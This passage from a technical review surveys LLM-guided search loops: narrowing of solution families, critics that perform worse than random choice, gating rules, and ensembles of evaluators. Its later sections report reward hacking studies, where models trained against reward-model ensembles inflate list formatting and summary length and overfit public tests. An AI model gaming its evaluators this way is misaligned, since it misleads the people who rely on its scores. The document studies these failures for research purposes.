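How the searches treated new approaches partly explains the difference. Across the 80 runs, a new approach whose first program beat the current best received a median of 59 further programs. If the first program was more than twice as slow as the current best, the median was 1, and 36 percent of such approaches never got a second attempt. The expert's approach appeared as a newcomer 18 times, 16 with Sonnet and two with DeepSeek. Its first program was slower than the current best in 16 of those cases, yet it produced the run's fastest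 program in 11 of the 18. Giving up too early was only part of the problem, because GPT-5.4 and Qwen never switched to the expert's approach in 40 runs.

### When concentration did no harm

Ran and colleagues included two control tasks in which a narrow search should be harmless. In the first, the search had to choose four dolphins from a smaller network of 62. The researchers found the true optimum by checking all 557,845 possible selections. The searches narrowed from about 33–50 effective nodes to 14–22 and reached a plateau early. Yet the average error for every combination of model and optimiser was within 5 percent of the optimum, and none of the 25 runs met the large-gap condition.

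The second control was a simple GPU operation called RMSNorm. All 25 runs produced programs that took less than half the expert's time, and 24 of the runs ended with at most two effective approaches. An even faster approach may exist, so this control is weaker than the dolphin network. Still, a test based only on families and plateaus would have marked many of these runs as failures.

The controls also show how much the diagnosis depends on the reference solution, which a search for something new usually lacks. If the best known solution is poor, a stuck search passes the test, and if an expert needed years to find that solution, a search with 200 attempts may fail for reasons unrelated to narrowing. Meeting all three conditions also doesn't prove that the narrowing caused the gap. Hints about better principles helped some of Ran and colleagues' runs but not others, so some searches may lack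 the skill to use a better idea rather than the idea itself.

The counts also depend on the cutoffs. With GPT-4o included, 49 of 82 ExLLM runs on the GPU operations met all three conditions. Changing the limit on families from 2 to 1.5 gave 47 runs, and changing it to 3 gave 50. The definition of a plateau mattered more. Requiring only 20 percent of the budget to remain gave 55 runs, while requiring 50 percent gave 36.

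### Evidence that focus helps

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 15 generators in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* seems to point the other way. They used eight tasks, two of each kind: planning a shortest route, writing prompts, discovering equations and designing bin-packing rules. Each run had 30 rounds, usually with ten proposals per round. No learned evaluator scored the candidates directly, although in the prompt tasks GPT-4o-mini responded to each prompt and a formula scored its output.

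Zhang and colleagues defined a candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier candidate:

novelty(a) = min_b D(a, b)

For packing rules, D compares the priorities that two rules assign in a fixed set of test situations, so rewritten code with the same behaviour doesn't count as new. For routes, it compares which pairs of cities each one joins. For prompts, it instead uses distances between text embeddings.

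Across 119 combinations of model and task, average novelty explained about 0.1 percent of the variation in final results. A model's ability to solve the task without search explained 10 percent. The best single predictor was how often a run improved on its previous best, which explained 20 percent. That is close to circular, because a run that improves more often will tend to finish higher.

The *local refinement rate*, the share of valid proposals that beat the parents shown in the prompt, is a finer and more informative measure. When Zhang and colleagues left this rate out of the analysis, models that made bigger changes to the parents had worse final results. When they included it, the size of the change no longer mattered, and the refinement rate was the strongest predictor. Bigger changes apparently led to worse results only because they were less likely to be improvements.

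Novelty did help under one condition. Zhang and colleagues measured how widely each round's candidates were spread and related this to the chance of a new record in the same round. All quantities were in standard deviations, and the estimated effect of novelty was

0.070 − 0.090 × spread

The effect of novelty was 0.16 when spread was one standard deviation below average and −0.02 when it was one standard deviation above. New ideas were productive when the search was otherwise concentrated, but close to useless when it was already scattered. These effects are small and correlational.

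An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the importance of refinement. They replaced a growing share of a good refiner's proposals with those of a poor refiner that was about as good at solving the task unaided. Results got steadily worse on the route and packing tasks, but the effect on prompts was weaker. Swapping the model changes more than its refinement rate, as they acknowledge, so the experiment can't isolate refinement as the cause.

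### Which edits raise the score?

Both studies assess a search by its candidates or its final score. Pelleriti and colleagues looked at the individual edits. Their dataset, EvoTrace, contains 121 runs of 100 iterations each, in which four open-source systems worked on six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. All the evaluators were exact programs. An LLM labelled each edit with one or more of nine types, and its labels agreed well with a researcher's on a sample of 200 edits.

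Changing numerical settings was the most common type of edit. Replacing a core part of the algorithm was much rarer but had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score, and making the same computation more efficient had 1.61 times the odds. Adding or removing an outside software library had the highest odds ratio, 3.58, but that figure is based on only 104 edits, and this was the only type of edit on which the LLM and the researcher did not agree well. The ratios don't measure how much the score rose.

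A search can also keep changing its programs without exploring anything new. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines the generator added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Deleted lines most often returned after about five iterations, for example when a setting changed from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and back again. A measure that compares each program only with its parent would count both changes as variety.

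To see how much the later rounds of a search achieve, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical problems and gave them to a classical optimiser, which had 24 evaluations and could adjust the numbers in a program but not its algorithm. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the final result of the full LLM-guided run. One run scored 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning a program from the middle of that run gave 0.886. Late focus on one program was worthwhile in these runs, but an ordinary optimiser could have made those improvements with far fewer evaluations.

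The contest problems allowed a direct check for over-optimisation. The search scored candidates on public test cases, and the team later rescored each program that had set a new best score on the contest's private tests. In 9 of 30 cases, the final program scored better than the starting program on the public tests but worse on the private ones, and three of these lost more than 200 points on the contest's rating scale. About as many cases improved on both sets of tests, and in the rest the private score did not change.

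On one problem, the system OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another system, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 although its public score had gone up. In both cases, the public evaluator ran every program correctly but had too few test cases to represent the problem. A count of families would not reveal this, because a search can overfit to the public tests with one approach or with ten.

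### How far do the findings conflict?

The findings seem to conflict mostly because Zhang and colleagues compared runs with one another, while Ran and colleagues compared each run with a better solution from outside. If every model settles on the same mediocre family of solutions, the model that refines it best ranks first and novelty looks useless, even though all the models are still far from the outside solution.

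Suppose family A starts with a score of 50 and can reach 70, while family B starts at 40 and can reach 100. Each proposal closes 5 percent of the remaining distance to its family's limit, and the search has 100 proposals.

| Use of the 100 proposals | Best score |
|---|---|
| All on A | 69.9 |
| Half on A, half on unrelated ideas that lead nowhere | 68.5 |
| Half on A, half on B | 95.4 |
| All on B | 99.6 |

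Among searches that never try B, the more focused one wins by 1.4 points. A study limited to such searches would correctly conclude that exploring more widely does not improve the score, but it would miss the 30 points lost by focusing on the wrong family. In this example, B starts behind A and overtakes it after only six proposals each, but a search that gives a new family just one more attempt after a weak start would drop B before then.

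Candidates that are close together can also belong to different families. Zhang and colleagues found that successful searches concentrated in a small region, but they did not label families, so these searches may have kept two related approaches or only one. Their runs were also short, and their selection rule drew parents only from the top fifth of candidates, which favours a generator that refines existing candidates.

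In Zhang and colleagues' data, rounds in which good candidates were spread over several regions were slightly less likely to produce a new record, either in that round or the next. Ran and colleagues, however, conclude that optimisers should maintain alternative principles. Both can be right if exploring alternatives slows progress at first but improves results later, since proposals from a second family rarely beat the record straight away. Neither study followed neglected families long enough to test this. Until one does, a fall in variety is a good reason to check a search, but it doesn't prove that something is wrong.

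### What to log during a run

The most useful record is the effective number of families, calculated separately for the best candidates and for the latest proposals. If the proposals are varied but the best candidates are not, selection is causing the narrowing. If the proposals are narrow too, the cause is the generator or the parents and advice it receives.

*Harmony Harness* recommends logging such a figure after every round, next to the held-out scores, and never using it for selection. A diversity measure that affects selection becomes another proxy, and the generator may satisfy it with new wording alone. Some designs, such as VendiEvolve, deliberately select for variety despite that risk, and they need a different measure to judge whether the variety is real.

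A few other figures cost almost nothing to record:

- the number of proposals each family received after its first appearance, which reveals approaches abandoned after one weak attempt
- the share of proposals that beat their parents, and the number of rounds since the last record
- the share of added lines that the same line of descent had deleted before

When progress stops and no better solution is known for comparison, two short experiments can help show whether the narrowing is harmful. The first gives the best program to a classical optimiser for a few dozen evaluations. If the optimiser matches the search's recent gains, the search has been reduced to tuning and its budget is better spent elsewhere. The second starts a fresh run without the old archive. If the new run reaches a better score with a different family of solutions, the first run was stuck. If it ends with the same family,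 the result is ambiguous, because that family may be the best one or the generator may always produce it.

The search also needs a second score that is kept out of the prompt, the archive and the selection rule. This score could come from private test cases, a simulator with different assumptions, or a reward model trained on other data. Only candidates that set a new record need it, so a run with a dozen records needs a dozen extra evaluations. Together with the number of families, the second score distinguishes cases that look the same on the search's own score.

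| Families among the best candidates | Search's score | Second score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Rising | Rising | Useful focus |
| Few | Flat | Flat | Stuck, or close to the best possible: try a fresh run |
| Many | Flat | Flat | Scattered effort, or alternatives that nobody develops |
| Few or many | Rising | Flat or falling | Over-optimisation of the evaluator |

The second score's errors must be independent of the first's, so a similar LLM judge is unsuitable. The second score also stops being an independent check once someone uses it to decide when to stop or which run to keep, because choosing the highest score favours results that it overrates by chance. In that case, the final result needs a further test on data that neither score has used.

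## Can an evaluator's advice make a search worse than no advice?

It can, at least when a weak model advises a short search. In an experiment by Du and colleagues, an LLM critic usually led the search to a worse result than random choice did. Critics have clearly helped in some other loops, so anyone who adds one needs to check whether it helps in theirs.

### Worse than random choice

The task was to choose a machine-learning model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a table of data. Du and colleagues defined 96 configurations from eight types of model, four sets of data transformations and three presets of settings. They trained and scored every configuration before any search began. Each search method then tried configurations by looking up their stored scores, so all the methods had the same options and the same score for each.

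The score was again the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Each search had eight rounds and followed the best-so-far rule, and the final comparison used held-out data. There were four conditions:

- **No critic:** the search picked an untried configuration at random each round.
- **Random feedback:** despite its name, this was a second random search with a different seed. It contained no feedback text, so it was not a placebo.
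- **Real critic:** an LLM read the scores so far and the list of untried configurations, gave its assessment and named the next one to try.
- **Oracle:** the search always picked the best untried configuration, which no real search could know.

With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, as the critic, the search finished below random search on seven of eight datasets, typically by about 0.03. On the ADULT dataset, the AUC fell by 0.245, from 0.93 to 0.68.

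In the real-critic condition, a single model call both wrote the critique and chose the next configuration. The experiment therefore compares an LLM's choices with random ones. It can't show whether the critique caused the poor choices or whether the same model would have chosen just as badly without writing one.

Under the best-so-far rule, a final AUC of 0.68 means that the search never tried a good configuration. This can happen because each model type has 12 configurations, so a search can spend all eight rounds on one poor type. Random search rarely misses every good configuration. In one logged run on ADULT, three types of boosted decision trees each scored above 0.92. Even if the 36 configurations of these three types were the only good ones, eight random draws would miss all of them only about 2 percent of the time.

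The result of that logged run was fine, although Du and colleagues present it as an example of harmful advice. The first choice scored 0.930, and the best-so-far rule kept it. Later choices drifted down to 0.651 while the critic's comments kept mentioning how well the first type of model had done. Those later rounds didn't improve the best score, but most later rounds won't in any search that starts near the maximum, whoever advises it.

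The 0.245 loss may also rest on little independent evidence. The critic ran at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer to the same prompt, so repeated runs may have followed almost the same path. Losses also occurred with more randomness, but the largest ones came at temperature 0.

### Why the direction of the errors matters

To see which errors harm a search, Du and colleagues took a sensible search policy and replaced a growing share of its choices with bad ones. Random replacements barely lowered the AUC, which fell by at most 0.005 on any of nine datasets even when every choice was random.

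Under the best-so-far rule, a poor choice wastes only one round, and the next random choice may pick a good configuration. If every choice is random, the search becomes the no-critic search, which did well on these tasks.

Errors in one direction are different because they keep the search away from the good configurations. When the team always substituted the lowest-scoring untried configuration, the loss reached 0.093 on the worst-affected dataset. Even so, the search usually tolerated such errors in well over half of its rounds. The sensible policy needed only one to three good rounds out of eight to get close to its best result, so between 1 − 3/8 = 63 percent and 1 − 1/8 = 88 percent of its rounds could be wasted. The measured limits were 60 to 90 percent of rounds on eight of the datasets and 100 percent on the ninth.

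These deliberate errors don't explain the size of the largest real loss. On ADULT, always choosing the worst configuration reduced performance by 0.084, about a third of the reduction with the real critic. No search can end with a worse result than one that always picks the worst untried option, so the two experiments must have differed in some other way, such as their starting point.

### When can advice beat random choice?

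Du and colleagues turned this reasoning into a simple model, in which each round of critic-guided search is one of three kinds:

- With probability q, the advice is competent, and the search gets the best of m random configurations.
- With probability β, the advice is misleading, and the choice can't improve on the best so far.
- Otherwise, the choice is random.

A competent round is worth m random draws, a misleading round is worth none and a random round is worth one. The expected number of draws per round is therefore

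qm + (1 − q − β) = 1 + q(m − 1) − β

Random search gets exactly one draw per round, so the critic gives the search more draws on average only if

q(m − 1) > β

If q = 0.3 and m = 3, then q(m − 1) = 0.6. With β = 0.3, eight rounds are worth 8 × 1.3 = 10.4 random draws, which is more than random search gets. With β = 0.7, they are worth 8 × 0.9 = 7.2, which is fewer.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Du and colleagues' counterexample uses the same q and m with β = 0.3, but half of all configurations score 1 and the other half score 0. A random round finds a 1 with probability 0.5. A competent round finds one unless all three of its draws fail, which has probability 1/8. The chance for a critic-guided round is then

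0.3 × 7/8 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.4625

The search does worse with the critic even though it gets more draws on average. The extra draws are concentrated in rounds where the critic's advice is good and one success is enough, while rounds where the advice is misleading have no chance of success.

The exact condition for a single round depends on F, the probability that a random draw fails to beat the best result so far:

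β < q(F + F² + … + F^(m−1))

In the counterexample, F is 0.5, so β would have to be below 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. When only one random draw in 20 brings an improvement, F is 0.95 and the limit rises to about 0.56. A critic that is a poor guide while improvements are easy to find could therefore become useful when they are rare.

Nobody has measured q, m and β for a real critic. The closest evidence is that the 8B critic's choices of model type differed much more from the oracle's (KL divergence 8.4) than Claude Haiku 4.5's did (3.2). This is consistent with errors in one direction but doesn't show how many rounds those errors spoiled.

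### How far the harm extends

Search guided by stronger critics mostly did about as well as random search. The table shows the difference in AUC between critic-guided and random search for four of the seven critics tested.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral 14B | Llama-3.3-70B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT | −0.245 | +0.001 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| ELECTRICITY | −0.072 | +0.012 | −0.031 | +0.006 |
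| JM1 | −0.080 | −0.002 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| KC1 | −0.028 | −0.001 | −0.023 | 0.000 |
| BANK-MARKETING | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.007 | +0.001 |
| CREDIT-G | +0.006 | −0.012 | +0.006 | −0.001 |

Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern. The 70B model scored below random search on five of the six datasets, while a newer 8B model from Mistral never fell more than 0.012 below it. Du and colleagues also chose these datasets partly because the original 8B critic had done badly on them, which makes any other critic look better. Differences of a few thousandths mean little, since random search averaged 0.941 on ELECTRICITY in one set of runs and 0.947 in another.

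The harm nearly vanished in a larger, longer search of 250 configurations and 20 rounds. The 8B critic's result on ADULT went from 0.245 below random search to 0.0003 above it, and its shortfall on JM1 shrank from 0.080 to 0.004. Both numbers changed at once, so it is unclear which one mattered. Extra rounds would give a search more time to move away from a poor type of model.

The same critic was harmless in most other tasks. It made no clear difference in credit scoring or text classification, and it helped slightly in choosing a forecasting method (+0.001) and in setting up a document-retrieval system (+0.007). Du and colleagues compare these results with the loss on ADULT, which exaggerates the contrast because ADULT had the worst result of their eight datasets.

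The design also left little room for a critic to help, because even the oracle beat random search by less than 0.01 on all 12 datasets in the collection. A bad critic could therefore hurt the search much more than an excellent one could improve it.

The harm may not be limited to these 96 configurations. Du and colleagues reran CAAFE, a published system in which an LLM designs new features for a table of data, with the same 8B model. CAAFE reduced the AUC on three of the eight datasets, by 0.030, 0.054 and 0.090, and never raised it by more than 0.004. But the largest loss was on CREDIT-G, the one dataset where the critic had done no harm. The LLM in CAAFE also generates features, so the rerun is evidence about weak LLM guidance in general, not about critiques.

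### Ignoring the critic after poor results

A *gate* is a rule that decides after each round whether the critic may influence the next choice. Du and colleagues' simplest gate checks whether the latest configuration beat the best so far. If it didn't, the search makes its next choice at random.

They also trained a detector to make this decision. Its training data came from CRITFAULT, their benchmark of about 3,840 search steps, half of them sensible and half deliberately bad. The detector uses the latest score, its difference from the best score and the share of rounds already used.

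In complete searches on six datasets, the critic without a gate averaged 0.0054 below random search. With the detector, the average was 0.0002 below random search, and with the simple gate it was 0.0005 above. A related gate, which tolerates small drops in score, averaged 0.0003 below random search on eight datasets, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.0014 to +0.0007. None of the gates guaranteed a result as good as random search on every dataset, partly because a gate can't recover rounds already wasted on the critic's advice.

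The gates therefore removed most of the average loss, but they only brought the search back to the level of random choice, which needs no LLM. They would be more useful in a task where good advice can improve the search more.

The detector did no better than the simple gate, although it identified a real critic's wasteful steps with an AUC of 0.98. That AUC is less impressive than it looks, because a step counted as wasteful only if it failed to beat the best score, and the detector's inputs included the difference from the best score.

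Trying several configurations per round may be a better defence. With an artificial critic that always gave misleading advice, a search that tried one configuration at a time lost 0.0183 on average across 12 datasets, while one that tried several in parallel lost 0.0004.

### When a critic interrupts an agent

Accurate criticism can also do harm if acting on it disrupts work that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict when an LLM agent would fail a multi-step task, with an AUC of 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

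On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the best version of this critic cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64.0 to 38.5 percent. Another agent, GLM-4.7, did no better than it had without the critic. The net change in the success rate is

p·r − (1 − p)·d

where p is the agent's failure rate without the critic, r is the share of those failures that the critic rescues, and d is the share of successes that it ruins. The critic helps only when p is greater than d/(r + d).

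For example, the agent Qwen-3-8B failed 89 percent of the tasks in a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The critic rescued about 12 percent of the failures and ruined about 56 percent of the successes. The failure rate was above the threshold of 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 82 percent, so the formula predicted a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The gain in the full test was 2.8 points.

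The interruptions themselves probably did most of the harm on HotPotQA. Qwen succeeded on 57 percent of questions without a critic, 51 percent with one, and 49 percent when the system interrupted it equally often at random moments. These agents had only one attempt at each task and no best-so-far rule to protect them.

### What the critic gets to see

In *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito, 2026), an LLM tuned the parameters of simple controllers for games and simulated machines. The system ran each proposed controller 20 times, and a critic then looked at some of the runs and suggested new parameters.

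In one version, the critic saw the best, worst and median runs. On CartPole, where the controller must balance a pole on a moving cart, 304 of 1,000 revisions made the controller worse. In 233 of these (76.6 percent), the critic had cited a worst run that scored below the median. On Pong, the share was 31.3 percent. Abu Hara and colleagues call this *salience bias*, the tendency to treat one striking failure as typical. One Pong controller averaged 2.95 out of 3. The critic focused on a single run that scored 2 and changed six parameters, and the average fell to 0.15.

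The percentages don't prove that the worst run caused each bad revision, because the critic may have cited it before good revisions too. Stronger evidence comes from a redesigned critic, which was given the median run and summary statistics for all 20 runs, and was told to leave good controllers mostly alone. Harmful revisions on CartPole fell from 30.4 to 13.7 percent.

In this improved system, the critic clearly helped. Abu Hara and colleagues compared the system with a search that used its second LLM call to make another proposal instead of a critique, and kept the better proposal. Both searches had 200 LLM calls and 4,000 runs of the controllers. The critic-guided search had a higher average reward in all ten environments, for example 475 against 338 on CartPole, where the maximum is 500. Part of the lead may come from the critic's more detailed prompt, since a version with a similar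 prompt but no view of the runs averaged 418.

### How much of the benefit comes from the advice?

Other systems also do better with a critic's advice. In *EvoSQL* (2026), which writes database queries, adding an LLM critic's diagnosis raised accuracy by 2.9 to 6.1 percentage points with three models, but by only 0.1 with a fourth. *JET* (2026) improves the programs that control LLM agents. Its average reward on held-out tasks was 0.687 when a judge added comments to its scores and 0.661 when it gave scores alone.

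Such gains don't always come from the content of the advice, because a critic also gives the generator a new prompt and another chance to revise. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects with a placebo. Two models wrote tests to catch bugs in programs. Real feedback listed the faulty programs each test had caught, while the placebo shuffled that information but kept the format and the overall counts.

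With real feedback, the share of faulty programs caught was 6.1 percentage points lower than with independent attempts for one model and 2.7 points higher for the other. With the placebo, it was 6.2 points lower and 3.2 points higher, so nearly all of the apparent effect came from the format or the overall counts. A follow-up on new tasks did not rule out a small benefit from accurate details for one of the models.

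Specific feedback can still help with repairs. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) reduced the feedback in a program search to a total score and the number of valid test cases. With less feedback, the share of partly failing programs fixed on the next attempt fell from 52 to 36 percent in one search method and from 57 to 35 percent in another. Final scores also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance. But in theorem proving, *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) found no clear benefit from an accurate error report over a plain instruction to try again. Showing one model its own failed proof lowered its success rate per attempt by 10 to 13 percentage points.

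### How to run a no-critic comparison

The basic comparison runs the search with and without the critic's comments, keeping the generator, archive, evaluator and selection rule the same. Du and colleagues replaced the whole LLM with random choice, which is a useful extra test but doesn't isolate the effect of the comments. Two further controls help to separate the effect of what the advice says from the effect of simply revising.

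| Control | What the generator sees | What the real critic's lead over it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | The usual candidates and scores | The critic's whole effect |
| Empty comment | The same, plus a neutral request to revise | The effect of the comment's content |
| Shuffled comment | The same, plus a real comment about another candidate | The value of advice that fits the candidate |

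*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) uses a control in which a model revises its answer without a critique. Every condition should also start from the same candidate. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026), which studied tuning models for tabular data, traced an LLM adviser's apparent advantage to the good default settings it started from. A classical search that started from the same settings matched it within a few evaluations.

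The budgets should match too. If the critic uses half of the tokens, the search without it should get those tokens for more proposals, along with the evaluations needed to score them. When evaluations use most of the budget, both searches should get the same number of evaluations instead. The comparison should also run for as many rounds as the real search will, since the largest losses Du and colleagues reported came from short searches.

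Each condition needs several runs, paired by task and starting candidate. If the differences between paired runs have standard deviation s, the number of pairs needed for a 90 percent chance of detecting an average difference δ is roughly

n = 10.5 · (s/δ)²

With s = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, that is 42 pairs. Running the no-critic condition twice with different seeds also helps, because it shows how many tasks succeed in one set and fail in the other by luck alone. Without this check, those changes would look like rescues or disruptions by the critic.

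The final candidates need a held-out score, preferably from a different evaluator. Counting the families in each condition will show whether the advice also narrows the search.

Counting how often the critic's proposals score below the best so far is a quicker test, but it doesn't work. Du and colleagues tried it and found that a strong critic often reaches a high score within a round or two, and nearly all of its later proposals fall short of that score.

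A result for one generator may not hold for another. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) found that larger models gained more from the same critiques, so the comparison needs repeating when either model changes. If the critic helps on some tasks and hurts on others, using it in only some rounds may be a reasonable compromise. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026), the best method for tuning the training of small language models used an LLM for suggestions in 30 percent of its trials and a classical optimiser in the rest.

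## Does scoring with several evaluators help?

Using several evaluators helps when they make different mistakes. If only one evaluator overrates a packing program, combining its score with the others' lowers the program's rank, but combining scores can't reveal the error if all of them overrate it. Language models make many of the same mistakes, so a panel of LLM judges corrects far fewer errors than the same number of independent evaluators would.

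### Ways to combine evaluators

A set of evaluators that score the same candidates is called an *ensemble*, or a *panel* if its members are LLM judges. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the members' scores into one:

- the mean, S̄
- the minimum, which is the lowest score that any member gives
- the penalised mean, S̄ − λV, where V is the variance of the members' scores and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a candidate

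Suppose three evaluators score one packing program 9, 5 and 5, and another 6, 6 and 6. The first program ranks higher by the mean, 6.3 to 6.0, but the second ranks higher by the minimum, 6 to 5. The second also ranks higher by the penalised mean with λ = 0.5, because the first program's variance of 3.6 lowers its score to 4.6. The right choice depends on why the first program received a 9. It may exploit a loophole in one evaluator, or that evaluator may be the only one to recognise a good new idea.

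All three rules are versions of one formula, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*:

−β ln(average of exp(−S_j/β))

A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the minimum. In between, the result is roughly the mean minus V/(2β). The choice of rule therefore determines how much disagreement between evaluators lowers the score.

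Researchers can also rotate evaluators, so that a different one scores each round, or keep one out of the search and use it only to check the results.

| Arrangement | Error it reduces | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Random error, and part of any bias that only some members have | Shared bias |
| Minimum | Overrating by some members but not all | Shared overrating, and underrating by any one member |
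| Penalised mean | Overrating that members disagree about | Shared overrating, and low scores for good but disputed candidates |
| Rotation | A bias that would otherwise act in every round | Shared bias |
| Held-out judge | None during the search, but it can expose the other evaluators' errors | Errors that it shares with them |

### Two evaluators and ten families

In the earlier ten-family example, the evaluator kept 30 percent of its favourite family's candidates and 10 percent of the others', and the favourite had 90 percent of the proposals after four rounds. If a second evaluator has the same bias towards a different family, averaging the two gives each favourite a survival rate of 20 percent, against 10 percent for the other eight families. The ratio of the two favourites to the rest then doubles every round, rising from 1:4 to 4:1 after four rounds, which gives the favourites 80 percent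 of the proposals. If the search instead uses the lower of the two rates for each family, every family survives at 10 percent and the shares don't change.

| Scoring method | Favourites' combined share after four rounds | Effective number of families | Chance that a neglected family produces the breakthrough in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 90% | 1.7 | 1.1% |
| Mean of two | 80% | 4.4 | 2.5% |
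| Two taking turns | 69% | 5.7 | 3.8% |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | 56% | 7.3 | 5.4% |
| Lower of the two rates | 20% | 10 | 9.6% |
| Any of these rules, if both evaluators share one favourite | 90% | 1.7 | 1.1% |

Taking turns slows the narrowing more than averaging does because growth multiplies over the rounds. In two rounds, averaging increases a favourite's lead over a neglected family by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4, while taking turns increases it by 3 × 1 = 3. With either method, the two favourites would still eventually crowd out everything else if the search continued.

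The lower rate stops the drift only if the evaluators agree about which 10 percent of the ordinary candidates should survive. If they decide independently and a candidate needs approval from both, the survival rates are 0.3 × 0.1 = 3 percent for each favourite family and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent for the rest. The threefold bias returns, now for two families, which together make up 95 percent of the candidates after four rounds. Requiring both approvals can therefore narrow a search more than using a single evaluator.

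Taking the minimum protects a search from the most generous evaluator, but it can nearly eliminate a new kind of candidate that the harshest evaluator underrates. Suppose one evaluator underrates an unusual family and keeps only 2 percent of its candidates, while the other keeps the normal 10 percent. Under the lower rate, the family falls from one proposal in ten to about one in 5,600 after four rounds. Under the mean, it falls to about one in 300, which leaves a better chance that it will reappear.

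### How much can averaging cancel?

Real evaluators usually share some errors but not all. If J evaluators have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean error is

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

This equals the variance from J_eff independent evaluators, where

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies these standard formulas to searches. As J grows, J_eff approaches a limit of 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.4, five evaluators are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise this above 2.5.

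In the earlier best-of-100 example, averaging five evaluators with independent errors would raise the winner's expected quality from 1.8 to 2.3, close to the 2.5 that a perfect evaluator would reach. If the evaluators' errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.4, averaging five would raise it to 2.0, and averaging an unlimited number would raise it to only 2.1.

Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't measure the error that all its evaluators share, as Afrin and Shihab show in a short proof. If a candidate's true quality were lower by some amount and every evaluator's error were higher by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same. The scores alone therefore can't show whether a candidate is excellent or overrated by every evaluator. Penalising disagreement doesn't help, because the disagreement is the same in both cases.

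### What ensembles of reward models achieved

The first systematic tests of whether ensembles reduce over-optimisation in language models came in 2023 and used trained reward models. Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained five small reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. In some runs they mislabelled 25 percent of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among people.

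They then took the best of up to 12,500 answers. Compared with a typical single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when answers were chosen by the ensemble's mean score, but not when they were chosen by its minimum or penalised mean. In reinforcement learning, these last two, more cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original generator.

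Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, again with different seeds. This let them compare ensembles whose five members had separate pretraining with ensembles whose members shared it. When the reward models, of 3 billion parameters each, chose the best of several summaries, the winners beat the original generator's summaries at these rates:

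| Evaluator | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with shared pretraining, mean score | 87.3% |
| Five with separate pretraining, mean score | 90.0% |

The reward model that determined these wins was larger but trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. A separate language model not trained on this data also preferred the ensembles' choices.

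Reinforcement learning against the ensembles still produced obvious reward hacking. In a task that rewarded helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent in the human preference data. Training on quality ratings doubled the length of summaries. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed their numbers, which left fewer facts to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that members may disagree about answers similar to their training data, but when the generator moves far from that data, they can all extend the same mistaken trend, so the ensemble shows no sign of uncertainty.

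The studies' results may differ partly because Coste and colleagues took their labels from the gold model and added random errors, so their five reward models had little systematic error to learn in common. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences instead. Consistent with this explanation, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, as an ensemble grows, optimising against it approaches the result of using the true reward if the members' errors are unbiased, but not if they share a bias.

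Adding reward models also can't make up for a shortage of data. The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues proved holds for any method of learning from a given set of comparisons, so an ensemble trained on the same comparisons may get closer to it but can't exceed it.

The cautious rules have had mixed results. Coste and colleagues warn that taking the minimum score can reduce performance because it is so conservative. Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse than the other rules overall, although it did slightly better than the mean with smaller reward models on one summarisation task. Differences between the rules were generally small.

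### How often do language models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent for random choice. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably exceed the random rate.

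Models from the same company shared more errors, but more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the best model from each company may therefore add less variety than it appears to.

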